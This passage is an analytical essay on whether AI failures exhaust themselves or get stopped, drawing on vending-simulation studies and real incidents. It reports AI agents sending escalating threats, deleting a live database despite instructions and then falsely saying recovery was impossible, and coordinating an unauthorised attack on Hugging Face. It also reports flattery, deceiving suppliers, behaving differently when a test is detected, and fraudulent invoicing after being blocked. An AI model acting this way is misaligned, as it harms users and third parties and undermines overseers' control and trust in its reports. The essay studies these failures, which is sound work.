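Incoherence compares one attempt with another, so it doesn't measure how harm grows. Suppose the second greenhouse system's errors doubled every day, from 2 degrees in either direction to 4, then 8, then 16. Its incoherence would still be 1 each day.

A coherent process can also limit itself. Every copy of the Slammer worm did the same thing, so its incoherence would have been close to zero. It still ran out of computers to infect within minutes. Whether a harm stops in time depends on how fast it grows, how large it can get and how long it takes for something to limit it. Harm caused by a model could have any combination of these at any level of incoherence.

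To learn whether an AI failure grows, researchers have to follow a single attempt from beginning to end. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) did this for false claims in long answers. A language model bases each word on the text it has already written, including any chance mistakes. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false if the previous claim was false, compared with 1.71 times in a model with 8 billion.

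Chakrabarti describes this as mistakes that snowball faster in bigger models. But the larger model was also much less likely to make a false claim after a true one, with a 29 percent chance compared with 74 percent in the smallest model. Multiplying by the ratios above gives the chance of a false claim after another false one, about 80 percent in the smallest model and 50 percent in the larger. If each claim depended only on the one before, a run of false claims would last five claims on average in the smallest model and two in the larger. So one false claim makes another more likely, but the runs usually end by themselves. The false claims still remain in the text, and a reader may act on them.

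Agents can also go wrong gradually. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compared successful and unsuccessful attempts at the same tasks across 11 model families. It found that chance led capable agents away from the approach that usually worked, and that this drift built up over many steps instead of starting with one early mistake. The drift didn't correct itself, but because it was gradual, someone watching an agent might have time to correct it, unless a single action did the damage.

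Incoherence may limit the total harm when many copies of a model are running. If 10,000 copies each add an error of +2 to the same total, the total ends up 20,000 too high. If each errs by +2 or −2 at random, the total will typically be off by about 200. But the harms cancel like this only if the errors are independent and the harm is reversible. If all the copies read the same misleading report, they may make the same mistake at once, even if each would have answered differently on another day.

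## Which limits apply to AI failures

A confused AI agent may waste its money until it has none left, or its owners may notice the waste and switch it off. So exhaustion and provoked responses can both limit AI failures. How much they help depends on what the agent needs to keep going and how long people take to notice the problem.

### Do confused agents run out?

In 2025 a newspaper let an AI agent run a vending kiosk in its offices with a starting balance of $1,000. According to Futurism, the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. This roughly fits the burnout argument, because the purchases served no consistent purpose and used up the money the agent needed to keep buying.

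Backlund and Petersson (2025) studied such failures in *Vending-Bench*, a simulation in which each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to find suppliers, order stock and set prices for a vending machine. A run ended early if the model couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

All the models tested, which were the leading ones of early 2025, had runs that went badly wrong. The trouble usually began with a small mistake about deliveries. A supplier's email gave an arrival date, and the model tried to stock the vending machine that morning, before the goods had come. Instead of checking again later, as a person would have, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one run declared the business closed, found that it was still paying the $2 fee, and reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. OpenAI's o3-mini started typing the names of its tools instead of using them, and achieved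 nothing for about 1,300 messages. The models rarely recovered, although Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash eventually worked out that its goods had arrived and began selling again.

These agents lost the ability to run a business, which supports the burnout argument, but some could still do harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier increasingly severe threats every day, and after 77 days of fees it demanded $30,926.50 within one second. The supplier was simulated, but a real one would have received the same messages. An agent needs only an email account to send threats, and $500 covers the daily fee for 250 days.

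Budget size did affect how long a run lasted. When Backlund and Petersson raised the fee to $5 for GPT-4o mini, every run ended before day 100. When they removed the fee, the model sold no more than before and often got stuck waiting for the next day.

#### The newest models

The leading models no longer break down in this way. A harder version of the test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. On its leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turns $500 into an average of about $15,500. The best models keep working at a steady rate all year. They are still far from expert, since a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000, according to an Andon Labs estimate in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

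A model can also make many mistakes without going broke. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), five recent models each managed 20 simulated vending machines in three 180-day runs. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting capital, but four of the five models did worse than a simple program that followed fixed inventory rules. In one run, Moonshot's Kimi K3 ordered another 80 units of a product when it had 2,158 in its warehouse and hadn't sold any for a month.

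An agent like this runs out of money and stops only if its mistakes cost more than it earns. As models improve, they earn more, so they can afford more mistakes.

Simulations may misrepresent how agents behave elsewhere, because some models detect that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2. The model identified the simulation as a test, treated failed suppliers and customer complaints as possible traps, and kept its orders small.

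In tests with real money, AI agents lost it slowly. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three of the newest models set up 15 real businesses, each of which lost between $18 and $503. Each business started with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours without human help (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). The average loss was about $183. At that rate the money would have lasted about two and a half weeks, a long time for a faulty agent to have a bank account and a website.

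#### Who pays for the computing

An agent's own money may have little to do with how long it runs. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment that gave seven models $300 each, a computer, and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing, and almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time. They spent about $360 of their combined $2,100. Running them cost about $2,800, more than they had in total, so their own money can't have kept them running.

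Computing can also be so cheap that nobody notices the waste. Shi and colleagues' figures imply that it cost about $3 to have the DeepSeek model manage 20 machines for half a simulated year.

People usually renew a computing budget when it runs out, because they want the work done. In Vending-Bench, a program told the model to continue whenever it stopped using its tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had declared its business dead by message 391, but the program kept prompting it until message 1,076. Automatic retries and automatic account top-ups at a company have a similar effect. Like the rescue of a bubble, they remove the limit just as it begins to act. A fixed budget that nobody may raise would be a safeguard, but someone has to set it in advance.

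### The flattering chatbot

The best-documented provoked response to an AI failure was complete about five days after the failure began. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, agreed with them too readily, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night OpenAI changed the instructions the model received with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

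That quick response could shorten the harm from the GPT-4o update, but it didn't limit how many people the update reached. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the release was complete in about a day. An epidemic spreads from case to case, which gives people time to act while it is small, whereas a software update can reach nearly everyone before anyone has complained.

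#### How people noticed

VentureBeat (2025) attributes the withdrawal to widespread reports that the model praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. OpenAI was also monitoring its own data that weekend.

OpenAI's checks before release had not stopped the update. The company had no specific test for flattery, the results of its general tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

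People often reward answers that agree with them, which made the trial users' approval misleading and also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on whether users gave its answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The company thinks that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check.

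Nobody intended this harm as a whole, so it was planless, but it wasn't incoherent. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals" from the ones the company wanted. The consistency probably helped people notice, because users could compare their conversations and recognise the same fault. If the update had made the model flatter one person, misquote a law to another and give a third a bad recipe, the complaints would have been harder to connect.

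#### Why subtler harm lasts longer

OpenAI accepts that its tests won't catch everything, and that it finds some subtle problems only when people use the model. It also says it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of an answer at the time, so it is little help in detecting advice that turns out badly months later.

A small fault can do more harm than a large one before anyone finds it. Suppose a medical AI system raises the rate of complications after an operation from 2 percent to 20 percent. If a hospital compares about 44 patients treated with the system to 44 treated without it, the standard formula for comparing two rates gives it an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. By then, about eight extra patients will have had complications.

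Now suppose the system raises the rate only to 2.2 percent. The hospital needs to compare about 80,000 patients with 80,000 others, and the extra complications come to about 160. The second fault is far less dangerous to each patient, but it harms twenty times as many before the hospital is likely to detect it. (The rates are invented, and the example assumes that someone is making the comparison at all.)

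#### When blocking the agent isn't enough

Responses can also fail if the agent finds another way to continue. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails to strangers that its email providers blocked it. It then sent invoices through a payment company. Qwen billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done, out of $12,431 billed by all the agents. Bottleneck Labs immediately cancelled the invoices.

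Qwen was bad at business, but its behaviour had an aim. It had instructions to make money, and blocking its email didn't remove them. One countermeasure is less likely to end an incoherent failure when the agent is carrying out a clear instruction in a muddled way, and most agents have clear instructions.

### What AI failures don't need

An agent that wipes a hospital's records usually runs on computers in a data centre elsewhere, which the damage doesn't affect. In this respect the agent is more like the oxygen-producing cyanobacteria than like a tumour, which dies with its host.

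AI systems do depend on people indirectly. A hospital may stop paying for an agent that loses its records, and a company whose agents keep doing damage will lose customers. But this limits the harm only when customers find out and decide to leave, so it is a provoked response, with the delays that involves.

AI systems also depend on electricity, chips and the people who maintain data centres. A disaster that destroyed enough of these would stop the systems that caused it. The harm would then have exhausted itself the way a tumour does when it kills its patient, since most of what people wanted to protect would already be gone.

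#### The flaw outlasts the episode

An agent's failure can end quickly and still recur, because the model behind the agent usually stays the same when the agent stops. One of Shi and colleagues' runs gives a small example. On day 163, GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, tried to send four units of a product to each of four machines when the warehouse had only three units left. The system refused, and the model sent the three units to one machine. Five days later it tried the same four impossible deliveries and corrected them in the same way.

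A flawed model can therefore act as a reservoir, in which a failure survives between outbreaks. OpenAI's fix for GPT-4o was unusually thorough because the company could replace the faulty version on its own servers for everyone at once. A company that has published a model for anyone to download can release a better version, but people can keep using the old one.

The largest incident so far involved OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. Many stopped at the same moment on 12 July. METR thinks something outside probably ended those runs, rather than the agents using up their budgets, but didn't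 confirm this. Related activity had begun earlier, and it resumed within a day when OpenAI restarted its tests after a clean-up. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same title, cites OpenAI's account that such activity went back to May and continued after 13 July. The incident is a mixed case for the burnout argument because the agents were coherent enough to coordinate for days, but mostly on the short-term aim of passing their test.

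After the incident, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants to know, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a company's planned fixes would reliably deal with the root causes. Ending the runs in which the behaviour occurred does not show whether either is true.

#### Many copies with one flaw

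Copies of an AI model are identical, whereas riots in different cities involve different people. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each use a copy of the same model, and each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing seriously on any given day. On average there will be one serious failure a day.

If the failures are independent, more than ten will happen on only about one day in 100 million. Engineers who can handle ten failures a day will almost always keep up, and they can learn from the failures as they arrive.

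If the failures all have the same trigger, such as an unusual date or a misleading update to a drug database, nothing goes wrong for an average of 27 years, and then all 10,000 copies fail on one day. The average is still one failure a day, but the engineers have no small failures to learn from beforehand, and then they have too many failures to handle at once. Hospitals might also have got rid of their older systems by then because the new one had worked so well.

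Real systems probably fall between these extremes, because copies receive different inputs. But even models from different companies can share a weakness. In Vending-Bench, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google mostly failed after the same misreading of a delivery date, though they then behaved in very different ways. A hospital that bought systems from several companies might therefore see them all fail at the same time, even if they failed in different ways.

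### One deleted database

A single command can do its damage before either limit takes effect. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an application with an AI agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts at the time, it deleted the application's live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

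The agent then told him that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin tried anyway, and it worked, but only because a backup existed. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data. A faulty system can therefore make damage permanent by misreporting it.

Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. This should protect later customers, but Lemkin depended on a precaution that someone had taken before the agent did anything wrong. A small risk per command adds up over many commands, so companies that let agents work on live data need such precautions even if deletions are rare.

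### The defender's best reply

A defender of the burnout argument can accept nearly all of this and still be reassured, because incoherent failures are often obvious. Nobody needs a special test to tell that an agent shouldn't report a $2 fee to the FBI, and a newspaper will notice if its vending kiosk buys a live fish. People correct the failures they can see, so even an incoherent failure that doesn't burn itself out rarely lasts long, and the next model is less likely to repeat it.

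The history of Vending-Bench supports this. The strange breakdowns of early 2025 had disappeared from the leading models by September 2026. Developers may have fixed those faults deliberately, or the faults may have faded as models improved in general.

But if people mainly correct the faults they notice, a growing share of those that remain will be inconspicuous or will benefit the person in charge. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three new models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An owner who looked only at the bank balance would have no reason to complain, because such deception can increase profits.

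Being conspicuous is not enough by itself, either. The attack on Hugging Face was hard to miss, and on the blog Planned Obsolescence, someone who investigated the attack calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a personal view, but the defender's reply does assume that there will be an early failure people can both see and survive.

The reply therefore holds best when people can restore whatever the agent works on, will notice its mistakes quickly, and can correct the model itself. An agent that drafts a company's invoices can meet these conditions if a person checks each invoice before it goes out and the company that makes the model acts on complaints. The conditions are much harder to meet for an agent that controls a chemical plant, where the first failure anyone notices may be an explosion.
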